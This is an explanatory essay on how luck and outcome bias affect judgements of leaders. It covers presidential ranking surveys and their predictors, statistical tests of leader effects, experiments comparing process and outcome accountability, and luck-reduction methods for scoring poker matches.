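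The top 11 presidents in Lindgren's survey were the top ten from Schlesinger Jr.'s 1996 survey plus Reagan, who rose from 25th to eighth. Part of that rise came from the scoring method rather than politics. Schlesinger Jr. had scored each "failure" vote as −2, three points below the next category, and Lindgren calculated that evenly spaced scores would have put Reagan 20th in 1996. Among presidents from McKinley onwards, Lindgren's panel still ranked Democrats about five places higher than Republicans.

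The panel may not have been balanced, because Lindgren collected no information about the respondents' politics. He believed the law professors split 12 to 11 between right and left, and he acknowledged that the historians and political scientists may have been more liberal. The law professors ranked Reagan fifth, and the historians ranked him 13th.

A second survey, in 2005, gave equal weight to self-described liberal and conservative scholars. Its top three were Washington, Lincoln and Franklin Roosevelt. They had also been the top three in the 2000 survey and, as the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *New Poll Attempts Balance in Presidential Rankings* pointed out, Schlesinger's top three in 1948. George W. Bush, then in office, came 19th of 40. History News Network's *Rating the President(s)* (2005) called this distinctly average but noted the "remarkable polarization of opinion" behind it. When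 half a panel thinks a president excellent and half thinks him terrible, the average matches hardly anyone's view, and it is inaccurate if either half is right.

Rankings also depend on who counts as an expert. In December 2025 the conservative media organization PragerU released a survey meant to correct what it saw as the left-leaning bias of earlier rankings. The Washington Times (2025) reported that 155 of the 535 people invited had replied, including Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. The respondents ranked Reagan third, Franklin Roosevelt 20th and Obama 38th.

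Just the Social Facts compared the ratings from PragerU's respondents with those from the 2018 panel. Republican and Democratic political scientists agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.899, while the correlation between the Republican political scientists and PragerU's respondents was only 0.765. PragerU's respondents rated Coolidge 24.9 points higher, the largest gap in that direction. Just the Social Facts suggests that PragerU's respondents were more conservative, that many were journalists, activists or talk-show hosts, and that they had absorbed a popular account in which Coolidge defended the Constitution against progressives. The instructions may also have contributed, since PragerU's *Presidential Rankings Survey* asked respondents to keep "adherence to the Constitution" in mind. A panel with equal numbers from each party could therefore produce quite different rankings depending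 on which Republicans the organizers invited and what instructions they gave the panel.

Giving the left and right equal weight also cannot correct an error that both sides share. Everyone on Lindgren's panel knew which presidents had won their wars and which had left office in disgrace, and this knowledge could have led both sides to give presidents too much credit for good luck.

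## Rankings of US presidents: how much is war, time in office and luck

Experts from both parties agree closely about which presidents were great, so party loyalty can't explain most of the differences in presidents' scores. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton spent 25 years looking for what does, and settled on six facts about each president. None of them describes how well the president made decisions, and some were outside his control.

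### Six facts that predict a president's rating

Simonton predicts a president's rating from six factors: how many years he served, how many of those were war years, whether he was assassinated, whether his administration had a major scandal, whether he had been a war hero, and his score for a trait called intellectual brilliance. In 1986 these factors accounted for 82% of the variance (a measure of how widely scores spread around their average) in Murray and Blessing's ratings. The weights below come from Simonton's slides, in *Personal and Situational Factors Predicting Greatness Ratings of US Presidents*.

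| Predictor | Weight, 1986 | Weight, 2006 | Did the president control it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years in office | 0.36 | 0.55 | Partly |
| War years | 0.35 | 0.24 | Partly |
| Scandal | −0.40 | −0.35 | Partly |
| Assassination | 0.20 | 0.24 | No |
| War hero | 0.33 | 0.18 | Only before taking office |
| Intellectual brilliance | 0.26 | 0.29 | A trait, so hardly |

A weight of 0.36 means that a president who served one standard deviation longer than average would score 0.36 standard deviations higher, if the other five facts were the same.

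Assassination is the clearest case of luck, since a president's murder cannot improve the decisions he had already made. The facts marked "partly" are harder to sort. Some presidents start wars, while others inherit them or come under attack. A scandal may be the president's own doing or the work of a dishonest aide. Voters may re-elect a president because he governed well, so a long time in office can reflect good decisions as well as good health or weak opponents. Outcome contamination, the share of a rating that reflects events the rated person did not control, could therefore be much smaller than 82%, and the equation cannot show how much smaller.

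A 1986 experiment helps show what the raters may be doing. Simonton asked students to rate leaders from invented profiles, without telling them about any decision the leaders had made. The students gave the facts roughly the same weights as he had found in the experts' ratings, and their ratings closely matched the experts' (0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match). Historians know far more, but a person could produce a ranking much like theirs from a few facts and a general idea of what a great leader is like.

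Simonton derived the brilliance scores from anonymous biographical extracts, which raters matched to a checklist of 300 adjectives. He kept the 110 adjectives that they could score reliably and reduced them to 14 traits using factor analysis, which groups items that tend to occur together. Presidents scored high on intellectual brilliance if the raters ticked words such as "curious", "inventive" and "artistic", and low if they ticked "dull". Thomas Jefferson scored more than three standard deviations above the average president, and Warren Harding scored two below it.

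Of the 14 traits, only brilliance had any association with greatness (a correlation of 0.56). It adds less to the full equation than that correlation suggests, because the other five facts alone account for 77% of the variance in Murray and Blessing's ratings.

### Why so few presidents make the estimates fragile

Simonton tested about 300 possible predictors on fewer than 40 presidents. At the usual 5% threshold, about 15 of 300 useless predictors would look significant by chance. To guard against this, he kept only predictors that worked with three different surveys, and he later found similar results with newer ones. But the surveys rate mostly the same presidents and agree closely with one another, so each extra survey adds little independent confirmation. If Lincoln was rated great for reasons unrelated to his murder, that coincidence would appear in every survey.

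The online appendix to *Presidential Greatness in a Polarized Era* shows how unstable such estimates can be. Its statistical model, built to measure party loyalty, also estimates how many points each of these facts adds to a president's rating on the 100-point scale.

| Fact about the president | All presidents in the model | Post-war presidents |
|---|---|---|
| Assassination | +27.3 | −27.6 |
| War hero | +6.9 | +13.6 |
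| Scandal | −6.9 | −25.6 |
| Each year in office | +4.1 | +5.3 |
| Each year at war | −1.1 | −3.0 |
| Winning a war | −2.2 | +4.8 |

In the full sample, assassination raises a president's rating as much as six and a half more years in office would. Perhaps raters give murdered presidents credit for the years they never got to serve. But among post-war presidents the estimated effect is just as large and negative, at −27.6. John F. Kennedy was the only one of them to be assassinated, so this figure is the gap between his actual ratings and what the model would have predicted for him from everything else, and it can't be used to judge the effect of assassination in general.

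War years also lower a president's predicted rating in this model, whereas they raise it in Simonton's equation. One likely reason is that the later survey covers more recent wars. George W. Bush, who had not yet served when Simonton first fitted the equation, had more war years than almost any other president and has a low rating. The two models also adjust for different variables.

The full-sample model uses 3,266 ratings. Judging by the published degrees of freedom, these came from about 113 people rating about 29 presidents each, and only 11 of the presidents were post-war. The model describes each president with eight facts, which with a baseline makes nine numbers to estimate from 11 presidents' averages. Almost any set of averages would fit well, and replacing one president could change the results completely.

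More raters would not help, because they would all be rating the same few presidents. The appendix gives the 27.3 points for assassination a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of only 0.8 points, but that calculation allows only for the relationship between one person's scores, not for the small number of presidents. If presidents who look identical on the eight facts still differ by 10 points for other reasons, an average based on three murdered presidents would be uncertain by about 6 points (10 ÷ √3), even with a million raters.

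### Do historians reward war deaths?

*War and Presidential Greatness* (Henderson and Gochenour, 2012) proposes another predictor of how presidents are rated, the number of military deaths in war under each president relative to population. It uses C-SPAN scores for 40 presidents, which range from 227 for James Buchanan to 902 for Lincoln. In its ranking of those presidents by military deaths relative to population, Lincoln comes first and the 22 presidents with no war deaths share 19th place.

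After adjusting for years in office, brilliance, war heroism, economic growth and assassination, Henderson and Gochenour found that each place higher in the death ranking was associated with 9.74 more points. Moving from 19th to first would add 175 points, slightly more than the standard deviation of the scores (163). They concluded that big wars cause historians to rate presidents highly, and they worried that presidents know this. A president who avoids a war gets little credit because people don't see the war that was prevented. Their example is Martin Van Buren, who kept the peace on the country's northern border and is now largely forgotten.

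The data in their appendix support a weaker conclusion. The 18 presidents with war deaths have an average score of 649, compared with 445 for the 22 without any. But Lincoln, Franklin Roosevelt and Washington have the three highest scores and the three highest death rates. The other 15 presidents with war deaths still average 605, but among them the number of deaths is practically unrelated to the score. This comparison does not adjust for other factors. It suggests that historians rate presidents who had a war above those who had none, but gives little reason to think that more deaths raise a president's score.

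Washington's place near the top is also questionable, because the deaths are from the Revolutionary War, which ended years before he became president. Henderson and Gochenour did not treat Dwight Eisenhower, another leading general, the same way, and they admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. In *Henderson and Gochenour on Presidential Greatness* (2012), a blogger objected that the equation already gives Washington credit as a war hero. The blogger also thought that some of the Civil War deaths should be assigned to Buchanan, since historians rank him so low because he failed to prevent that war. When the blogger set Washington's figure to zero and gave Buchanan the same figure as Lincoln, the link between deaths and ratings vanished.

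The objection to Washington's figure is strong. The change to Buchanan's is more debatable, because it counts the same deaths twice and gives the largest possible figure to the president with the lowest score, which was bound to weaken the link. This change probably accounts for most of the weakening. In a simple comparison without other factors, correcting Washington's figure alone reduces the effect of one place in the ranking from 18.0 to 15.9 points, and changing Buchanan's as well reduces it to 10.2. Still, a result that depends on which president is blamed for one war is not secure evidence of what historians reward.

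Henderson and Gochenour's table has other errors. It gives Richard Nixon 1.69 years in office, apparently a copy of his economic growth figure, when he served five and a half. It also omits William McKinley's assassination, so their equation's estimated effect of assassination (194 points) depends entirely on Lincoln and Kennedy.

Even if the link is real, historians may be rewarding good responses to crises rather than deaths. The blogger suggests that great decisions require high stakes, and that people are willing to risk their lives when the stakes are high. On this view, Lincoln ranks first because he responded well to a terrible situation, and the deaths measure how terrible it was. That would make the ratings less perverse, but luck would still matter a great deal, because a president with equally good judgement and no crisis would have no chance to show it. Theodore Roosevelt complained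 of this after leaving office, but historians ranked him among the greats anyway, according to *A Path to Greatness?*, The Wilson Quarterly's summary of an article by the political scientist David Gray Adler.

Reilly and Geloso repeated the analysis with more historical data and more control variables. They found that historians have tended to reward presidents for intense wars in surveys since 2000, but did so less in surveys from the mid-to-late twentieth century. If so, the preference is not a fixed feature of how people judge leaders. This finding can be consistent with the penalty for war years in the 2018 ratings, because a war can be long without being intense. In Henderson and Gochenour's equation, each extra war year lowers a president's score by 19 points once deaths are included, although the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect.

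### Leaders who died in office

Even if ratings follow events, a president could still deserve credit for events he caused. Researchers use the term "leader effect" for the part of a country's, firm's or team's results that is due to who led it. This effect is hard to measure because leaders do not come and go at random. For example, voters tend to remove governments during recessions, so the next leader often takes over just as the economy is about to recover anyway.

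Kellogg Insight's *Do Leaders Matter?* (2007) describes a study by the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken of leaders who died in office from illness or accident. They chose these cases because the timing of such a death should have nothing to do with the economy. In data from 130 countries since 1945, they found 57 such deaths and compared economic growth in the leader's last two years with growth in the successor's first two. Growth changed more than it normally does from one period to another. They estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. They found a clear effect in autocracies but did not find one in democracies.

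A leader's sudden death can also disrupt an economy, no matter who takes over. Timothy Besley and colleagues later found that annual growth fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points in the five years after an unexpected change of leader. Replacing leaders at random should not lower growth on average, so part of what Jones and Olken measured may have been disruption. They tried to limit this by also running the comparison without the first year or two after the death.

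### Shuffling the terms of office

*Leadership or luck?* (Berry and Fowler, 2021) introduces randomization inference for leader effects (RIFLE), a test that uses every change of leader. The test has four steps.

1. Calculate each leader's average result and record how much of the variance these averages explain (r²).
2. Shuffle the order in which the leaders served within each country, city, firm or team, keeping the length of each term the same.
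3. Calculate r² again for the shuffled leaders.
4. Repeat the shuffling many times and count how often the shuffled r² is higher than the real one.

Suppose a country's economy grew by 4%, 4% and 1% in three successive years, and that leader A served for the first two years and leader B for the third. Each leader's average then matches growth in every year they served, so r² is 1. If B had served first and A for the last two years, A's average would be 2.5% and r² would be only 0.25. In the actual order, growth changed when the leader changed, as one would expect if leaders affect growth. One case with two possible orders is too little to prove such an effect, but the same comparison across hundreds of leaders can prove it.

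The shuffling is necessary because r² can be high even when leaders have no effect. In Berry and Fowler's data on American cities, mayors explain 60.8% of the variance in employment growth, and randomly shuffled mayors explain 60.6%. Some cities grow faster than others for decades, so whoever is mayor appears to explain the growth.

| Leaders | What Berry and Fowler found |
|---|---|
| National leaders | Clear effect on economic growth overall (*p* = 0.003) |
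| – in countries that were always autocracies | Some evidence (*p* = 0.053) |
| – in countries that changed system | Strong evidence (*p* = 0.006) |
| – in countries that were always democracies | Little evidence (*p* = 0.506) |
| US governors | Effects on state revenue, federal aid and property crime, but not on income or employment |
| Mayors of large US cities | No effect on the economy, city employment and pay, or crime |
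| Chief executives of large US firms | An effect on one of nine measures, cash holdings |
| Sports coaches | Effects on winning in all six leagues studied |

The *p* value is the share of shuffles that did at least as well as the real order. For national leaders as a whole, Berry and Fowler estimate that the leader effect is about 24% of the variation in growth, measured in standard deviations (1.5 points for leaders against 6.0 for growth). Measured in variance, as Simonton's 82% is, the leader effect is only about 6%.

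Even if the test finds no effect, the job may still require skill. If firms are all good at choosing chief executives, those executives will perform about equally well, and the test will find no differences between them. Democracies may likewise select leaders of similar ability. The test also has trouble detecting small effects, and Berry and Fowler's version counts only results during a leader's own years in office.

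Firing leaders after bad results, as sports teams often do, could make leaders seem to matter when they don't. To check, Berry and Fowler simulated leaders who made no difference but lost their jobs after bad results as often as real ones do. The test should have wrongly found an effect 5% of the time, and it did so 3% to 8.5% of the time, depending on the setting. These departures from 5% are too small to explain the results for coaches, most of which were far beyond the usual threshold for statistical significance.

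The test shows that some leaders are better than others, but not which ones. To assess individual football coaches, Berry and Fowler simulated 10,000 leagues in which all coaches were equally good. A coach matched Bill Belichick's record over his first 17 seasons with New England in only five of those leagues, so luck is a very poor explanation for his success. But a coach matched the best first season in the league's history, Adam Walsh's in 1945, in 62% of them. Walsh's next season was mediocre, and he never coached professionally again. No coach's record was distinguishable from luck until he had served five seasons, and a one-term president serves only four years.

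### How much credit a growth record earns

In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) tried to estimate how much individual national leaders have contributed to economic growth since 1950. They tested the obvious measure, average growth during a leader's time in office, in simulations where they knew each leader's true effect. It was typically wrong by 3.22 percentage points. Assuming that all leaders were equally good, whatever the growth figures, gave a typical error of 1.5 points. In the journal version, Easterly and Pennings (2025) call the average "mostly useless" for measuring a leader's contribution.

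The average fails because good and bad years caused by luck are much larger than the differences between leaders, and few leaders serve long enough for the luck to cancel out. Easterly and Pennings adapted a remedy from research on schoolteachers, who also get credit or blame for noisy results. The remedy, called shrinkage, moves each leader's figure towards the average according to how noisy it is. In a simplified form,

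credit = observed excess × L² ÷ (L² + e²/T)

where the observed excess is how far growth was above the norm, L is the standard deviation of true leader effects, e is the standard deviation of yearly noise and T is the number of years in office. The noise in an average of T years has a variance of e²/T, so the fraction is the share of the variance in leaders' averages that comes from the leaders themselves.

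Suppose L is 1 percentage point, e is 5 points, and growth averaged 3 points above the norm over a leader's five years. The fraction is 1 ÷ (1 + 25/5), or one-sixth, so the leader gets credit for 0.5 of the 3 points. If leader effects and noise both follow a bell curve, the chance that this leader is better than average is only about 71%.

| Case | L | e | T | Credit for 3 points above the norm |
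|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volatile economy, 5 years | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Volatile economy, 20 years | 1 | 5 | 20 | 1.3 |
| Established democracy, 4 years | 1.04 | 2.62 | 4 | 1.2 |
| Established democracy, 8 years | 1.04 | 2.62 | 8 | 1.7 |

Easterly and Pennings estimate that leaders' contributions to growth vary somewhat less in established democracies than elsewhere (1.04 points against 1.35), but the gap could be due to chance. Berry and Fowler, by contrast, found little sign of leader effects in democracies. Growth is also steadier in democracies, which makes a leader's contribution easier to see.

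The full method also removes growth that a leader's country shares with the rest of its region, and part of the country's typical growth. With this method, Easterly and Pennings could distinguish only 44 of 646 leaders from the average with 95% confidence. Only 15 of those 44 were among the 25 best or 25 worst by raw growth. The top leader was Seretse Khama, Botswana's first president.

Eisenhower and Nixon are both on the negative list, each with an estimated effect of −1.34 points a year. American growth is steady enough that the method keeps about 70% of each president's adjusted figure, compared with one-sixth in the example above. But the result depends heavily on the comparison group, and their scores are low partly because Europe, which is in the same group as the United States, was growing fast at the time. A historian could reasonably object that countries rebuilding after a war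 are a poor standard for judging an American president.

Deng Xiaoping, whom many people credit with China's economic rise, does not stand out from the average, because Chinese growth was volatile and was also high under most of the country's other leaders. Easterly and Pennings acknowledge that their approach would give too little credit to someone like Deng, who may have changed his country permanently. If a leader's reforms raise growth for decades, most of the benefit appears in later leaders' records, and the reformer looks less exceptional beside them.

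## Holding people to account for how they decide or for what results

A country's growth record is a poor guide to how well one leader governed, but organisations still have to evaluate people whose results depend partly on luck. They can hold people accountable for the process, by asking them to justify how they decided, or for the outcome, by rewarding or penalising them for what happened. In experiments, process accountability improves judgement only in some tasks, and reviewers find it hard to ignore a result they already know, which limits its use as a remedy for outcome bias.

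### Ouchi's two questions

The management scholar William Ouchi argued that the choice between judging how people decide and judging their results depends on whether an organisation can measure results and whether it knows which steps produce them. His paper *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* (1979) gives an example of each combination.

| | Knows which steps work | Does not know which steps work |
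|---|---|---|
| **Can measure results** | Check either (Apollo Moon programme) | Check results (fashion boutique) |
| **Cannot measure results** | Check behaviour (tin-can factory) | Choose people who share the organisation's values (research laboratory) |

A supervisor in a tin-can factory can tell that the cans are good by watching everyone follow the right steps. Nobody can write rules for choosing dresses that will sell, but a boutique can track each buyer's sales, profit margins and markdowns. A research laboratory can't rely on checking either steps or results, because no rules lead reliably to discoveries and people may take 50 years to appreciate one. Ouchi thought such organisations had to hire people whose long training had taught them to care about the right things.

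The Apollo programme could judge its work by whether the capsule came back, but it also had hundreds of controllers monitor every step because a single failure would have been so damaging. Process checks are therefore worth paying for when an organisation cannot risk learning from failures, even if it can measure results perfectly.

Ouchi's table leaves out luck. A boutique can measure a buyer's sales exactly, but a warm spring may have caused half of them.

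### When explaining a judgement helps

Early laboratory studies mostly favoured process accountability, though its benefits were sometimes narrow. In 1996 Siegel-Jacobs and Yates asked people to judge others' attitudes and state their confidence. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2017) reports that process accountability did not make these judgements more accurate overall. In one experiment it improved calibration, which is perfect when statements given a 70% chance are true 70% of the time. In another it improved discrimination, the ability to give true statements higher probabilities than false ones. Process accountability also led people to use more irrelevant information.

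De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, found that the benefit depends on the task. In the first of their three studies (also in de Langhe's dissertation, *Contingencies*), 131 students learned to predict how popular eight mobile phones were with elderly customers. The phones differed in colour, shape and number of buttons. Each student made 120 predictions and saw the correct answer after each one. Some students expected to be interviewed about their strategy and scored on how well they justified it, while the others expected to be scored only on accuracy.

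For half of the task conditions, the features simply added up. Leaving out a small random error, the formula was

popularity = 1 + 3*a* + 2*b* + *c*

where *a*, *b* and *c* are each 1 or 0, depending on the phone's features. In the other conditions, the researchers took this sum, *S*, and bent it into a curve:

popularity = 7 − ⅔ × (*S* − 4)²

A student can learn the additive rule one feature at a time. Under the curved rule, a phone with all three features and a phone with none both score 1 for popularity, while phones in between score up to 7. The average score is about 4.7 with or without any given feature, so studying the features separately doesn't help. Remembering whole phones and comparing new ones with them works better.

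Students who had to justify their process made better predictions on the additive task, but the researchers found no significant difference on the curved one. A second study, with 87 students, had the same pattern. On its additive task, the typical error on a 0-to-10 scale was 2.46 points under process accountability and 2.73 under outcome accountability. In a third study, which used only an additive task, the errors were 1.38 and 1.71. The students who benefited most had scored low on a reasoning test or described themselves as less analytical. Having to explain themselves apparently made them look for rules, which the more analytical students did anyway.

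*Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) cites these studies as evidence that outcome accountability improves performance on the harder kind of task. The studies found only that process accountability lost its advantage on those tasks.

None of the three studies had a group without accountability, so process accountability may have helped or outcome accountability may have done harm. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by comparing people who had to justify their judgements with people who did not. Participants used the legs, wings, antennae and spots of invented bugs to estimate how poisonous they were. Having to justify judgements made no difference to accuracy or strategy among 144 people on a task that favoured memory, or among 110 people on an additive task. It only made people slightly less confident immediately afterwards.

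This suggests that the harm from outcome accountability may explain the earlier gap, but the test was weak. Participants had to explain themselves in only 20 of 250 training trials, and everyone earned money for accurate estimates, so even the comparison group was partly accountable for outcomes.

Pressure for results can do harm. In a 1986 experiment that de Langhe describes, Arkes, Dawes and Christensen asked people to guess from three grades whether a student had graduated with honours. They gave participants a simple rule and told them it would be right 70% of the time. Participants whose reward depended on accuracy abandoned the rule more often and did worse. Someone who follows the rule perfectly is still wrong three times in ten, and pressure for results can tempt them to treat those errors as a reason to try something else.

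Schulz-Hardt and Rollwage (2023) could not replicate a 2009 finding that accountability reduced loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. Neither process nor outcome accountability had any effect in their first two experiments. A third experiment, which followed the original procedure closely with almost twice as many participants, also failed to replicate the finding.

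### Ten months of geopolitical forecasts

Most of these experiments lasted a single session and had correct answers that the experimenters knew. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) studied 1,850 volunteers in a ten-month forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The forecasters gave probabilities for up to 137 events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015, and could change their forecasts at any time. They all took a 90-minute course in good forecasting habits, such as checking how often similar events had happened before. Chang and colleagues then randomly assigned them to process, outcome or hybrid accountability.

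Forecasters held accountable for outcomes received Brier scores, which add up the squared gaps between their probabilities and what happened. The best score is 0 and the worst is 2. Someone who gives 75% to the event that occurs and 25% to the alternative scores 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125.

Process-accountable forecasters received a monthly score out of 100. Half of it measured habits that had correlated with accuracy in the previous three years, including frequent updates and links to sources. The other half came from trained forecasters in another part of the tournament, who rated the written explanations without seeing the author's name or probability estimate. In the hybrid group, accuracy and process counted equally.

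| Accountable for | Brier score of the group's average forecast (lower is better) | Readings of an explanation that led the reader to change a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |

Outcome accountability produced the most accurate group forecasts, and its lead over process accountability grew during the season. Individual forecasters in these two groups did about equally well on early questions, but the outcome group did better on later ones. Process accountability produced more persuasive explanations. Readers who changed their forecasts moved in the right direction 85% of the time, and they improved by about the same amount whichever group wrote the explanation.

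Forecasting resembles Ouchi's boutique, because anyone can check the results but nobody knows exactly which steps lead to a good forecast. Forecasters also answer enough questions to reduce the role of luck. The reported statistics imply that the outcome group's lead over the process group averaged only 0.053 points but varied by about 0.17 points from one question to the next. In a tournament of ten questions, the process group would have finished ahead about one time in six by luck alone.

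Some of the outcome group's advantage may have come from better feedback. Its members received accuracy scores throughout the season, whereas process-accountable forecasters learned what had happened but got no detailed breakdown of their scores until the end. Chang and colleagues also report a much worse score, 0.411, for forecasters with no accountability, but this comparison is less reliable because those forecasters received no feedback and joined through a separate recruitment drive.

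The advantage may also disappear when results are too random. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a University of Pennsylvania dissertation, found that accountability generally did not improve performance on highly random or politically charged tasks, and sometimes made it worse.

### Doctors and directors

Medical reviewers and courts usually examine a decision because something has gone wrong, so they already know the result. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care* (1991), Caplan, Posner and Cheney tested whether knowing the result affects expert reviewers. They took 21 cases in which a patient had been harmed under anaesthesia and wrote a second version of each, with the same care but with a temporary injury made permanent or a permanent one made temporary. They asked 112 anaesthetists to rate the care, showing each only one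 version of a case.

Changing the injury in a case summary from temporary to permanent lowered the share of anaesthetists' ratings that called the care appropriate by 31 percentage points. The opposite change raised it by 28 points. A reviewer might reasonably suspect that a worse injury reflected a mistake the summary left out. But the anaesthetists could also answer that the care was impossible to judge, so they didn't have to infer its quality from the outcome.

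Kamin and Rachlinski's experiment about a drawbridge and a flood (1995) suggested that juries may face the same problem. Some of the mock jurors also heard a warning about hindsight before they gave a verdict, but their verdicts did not differ significantly from those of the other jurors. Telling people to judge the process evidently does not guarantee that they will. A hospital could instead remove the outcome from the file before a reviewer sees it, but a court can rarely hide the harm that led to the case.

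American company law takes another approach and limits what courts review. Under the business judgment rule, judges generally ask whether the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and believed that they were serving the company's interests, not whether the decision was wise or turned out well. Checking whether directors read a report leaves less room for hindsight than deciding whether a precaution was reasonable, which requires a juror to estimate a risk after the disaster has happened.

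The rule can also count against directors who appear to have got a good result. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), a buyer had offered far more than the market price for a company. The Delaware Supreme Court still held that the directors had breached their duty by approving the sale after a two-hour meeting, with no study of what the company was worth.

### Paperwork and conformity

The main objection to process accountability is that people may follow procedures only for show. Directors who know that a court will check their procedure have a reason to produce a thick file, whether or not it helps them decide. Patil and colleagues describe this worry as "cosmetic compliance", as when a personnel manager pretends to follow equal-opportunity rules while minority employees still fail to advance. Process accountability can also encourage conformity. Employees who follow standard practice can defend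 themselves if things go badly, so they have little reason to question a practice that no longer works.

Laboratory experiments may have understated both problems. Patil and colleagues point out that experimenters rarely told participants what counted as a good process. People who don't know what a reviewer wants have to consider a question from several sides, but employees usually know which procedure their managers prefer.

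The forecasting tournament gave participants clearer guidelines, and its results support part of the objection. Forecasters who reported using the recommended techniques more often were also more accurate, and this relationship was equally strong in all three groups. That is hard to explain if the process group followed the guidelines only superficially. But its members had the strongest incentive to use the techniques and still forecast less accurately than both other groups, including people rewarded for accuracy.

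Defenders of process accountability can reply that people also manipulate results. In a 2013 study that Patil and colleagues describe, participants read about teachers who had manipulated test scores under an outcome-based system. Liberals mostly blamed the system and wanted to judge teachers by process instead. Conservatives mostly blamed the teachers and wanted stricter outcome accountability. When the cheats were corporate managers who had manipulated figures on minority advancement, the two sides swapped positions. People seem to choose a form of accountability partly according to whom they trust, and evidence of cheating does little to change their minds.

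Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, argue that intelligence agencies get blamed for both false alarms and missed threats, even when nobody could have predicted the event. In their view, this blame encourages "bureaucratic symbolism", or empty paperwork, instead of real reform. They recommend measures of forecasting accuracy that politicians on both sides can trust, which would let an agency point to its whole record after a single failure.

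Organisations can also check whether an approved process still fits the work. In *Board Oversight of AI*, Erpenbach applies this to companies that approve an AI system to aid decisions. Staff may gradually defer to the system until their sign-off is a formality, even though the paperwork is still in order. Erpenbach recommends that boards ask at each review what the system now does and who relies on it, and consider reopening the approval after a major update or a change of supplier.

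Holding people to account for both process and outcomes is the remedy with the most direct experimental support. In the tournament, individuals accountable for both were about as accurate as those accountable only for outcomes, and their explanations were nearly as persuasive as those of individuals accountable only for process. Some investment firms similarly limit the risks their staff may take and reward returns within those limits. Patil and colleagues warn that people with two competing goals often concentrate on one and neglect the other. The tournament tested only an equal weighting, so it gives little guidance on how much each part should count elsewhere.

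## Poker, forecasting and trading agents: taking luck out of results

An evaluator who has to judge by results can sometimes remove part of the luck first. This is easiest in poker, where the evaluator knows the odds of each card. Nobody knows the true odds of an election result or a rise in share prices, so evaluators need many results to judge forecasters and traders. Those results are often less independent than they look.

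### How many hands a poker match needs

In heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, two players bet on private cards and on shared cards dealt face up. They measure winnings in big blinds, a big blind being the larger of two forced bets that start each hand. Suppose one player is better by 0.05 big blinds a hand, and the result of a single hand has a standard deviation of 10. The average over *n* hands then has a standard error of 10 ÷ √*n*, and its 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. An observed lead of 0.05 is distinguishable from zero only if

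1.96 × 10 ÷ √*n* < 0.05

which means more than (1.96 × 10 ÷ 0.05)², or about 154,000 hands. Even a match of that length would give the better player only an even chance of a clear result, because the observed lead will fall below 0.05 about half the time. An 80% chance requires about 314,000 hands.

*AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) describes a contest in which four professionals played 80,000 hands of poker over seven days against a program called Claudico. The program lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands, a margin that professionals consider huge, but the result was only on the edge of statistical significance. In the paper's own test games, the standard deviation was about 13 big blinds per hand. That much variation gives a margin of error after 80,000 hands of about 9 big blinds per 100 hands, almost exactly what Claudico lost.

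### Subtracting the luck of the cards

AIVAT (action-informed value assessment tool) is a form of variance reduction, which means it subtracts a known chance component from a result so that it takes fewer trials to show who is better.

1. Choose a value function, a formula that estimates how much a player can expect to win from each situation in the game.
2. For each card dealt, average the estimates for all the cards that could have come, and subtract the estimate for the card that did come. A lucky card gives a negative correction and an unlucky card gives a positive one.
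3. Do the same for the choices of any player whose strategy the evaluator knows. Good poker programs randomize, perhaps betting 70% of the time and checking 30% with the same cards, so they can be lucky in which option they happen to pick.
4. Average the final result over all the private cards that this player could have held, weighted by how likely the player was to reach the same point with them. The opponent could not see those cards and would have acted in the same way.
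5. Add the corrections to that average.

An example shows why the value function does not have to be accurate. A player wins 10 chips if the last card is a heart, which happens 20% of the time, and nothing otherwise, so the player's true average is 2 chips. In every row below, the value function correctly estimates that the player wins nothing without a heart, but its estimate for a heart changes from row to row.

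| Estimated winnings with a heart | Corrected result, heart | Corrected result, no heart | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 10 | 0 | 2 | 4.0 |
| 10 (right) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 (too low) | 6.8 | 0.8 | 2 | 2.4 |
| −5 (backwards) | 14 | −1 | 2 | 6.0 |

With the estimate of 4, for example, the average estimate before the card is 0.8. A heart brings a correction of 0.8 − 4 = −3.2, and any other card brings a correction of +0.8. Weighted by their probabilities, these cancel out (0.2 × −3.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0). They would cancel out with any estimates, because each correction is the average estimate minus the estimate for the card dealt. A poor value function therefore removes less noise, and a very poor one can add noise, but neither changes the expected score. For the same reason, players can't raise their expected score by changing how they play to suit the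 value function.

The improvement depends on how good the estimates are. In Leduc hold'em, a tiny poker game that researchers use for tests, Burch and colleagues had two copies of a near-perfect strategy play each other and took their value function from the same strategy. AIVAT reduced the standard deviation by 99.8%, even when it used only one player's strategy. When one copy faced an opponent that called or raised at random, the reduction was 75%. In full no-limit hold'em, with a crude value function, the standard deviation fell by about 68%, from 26.0 chips to 8.1. At that level, the match in the example above would need about 15,000 hands instead of 154,000.

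AIVAT still measures results rather than the quality of individual decisions, such as whether a bet was wise. It also doesn't remove luck that comes from the choices of an opponent whose strategy is unknown.

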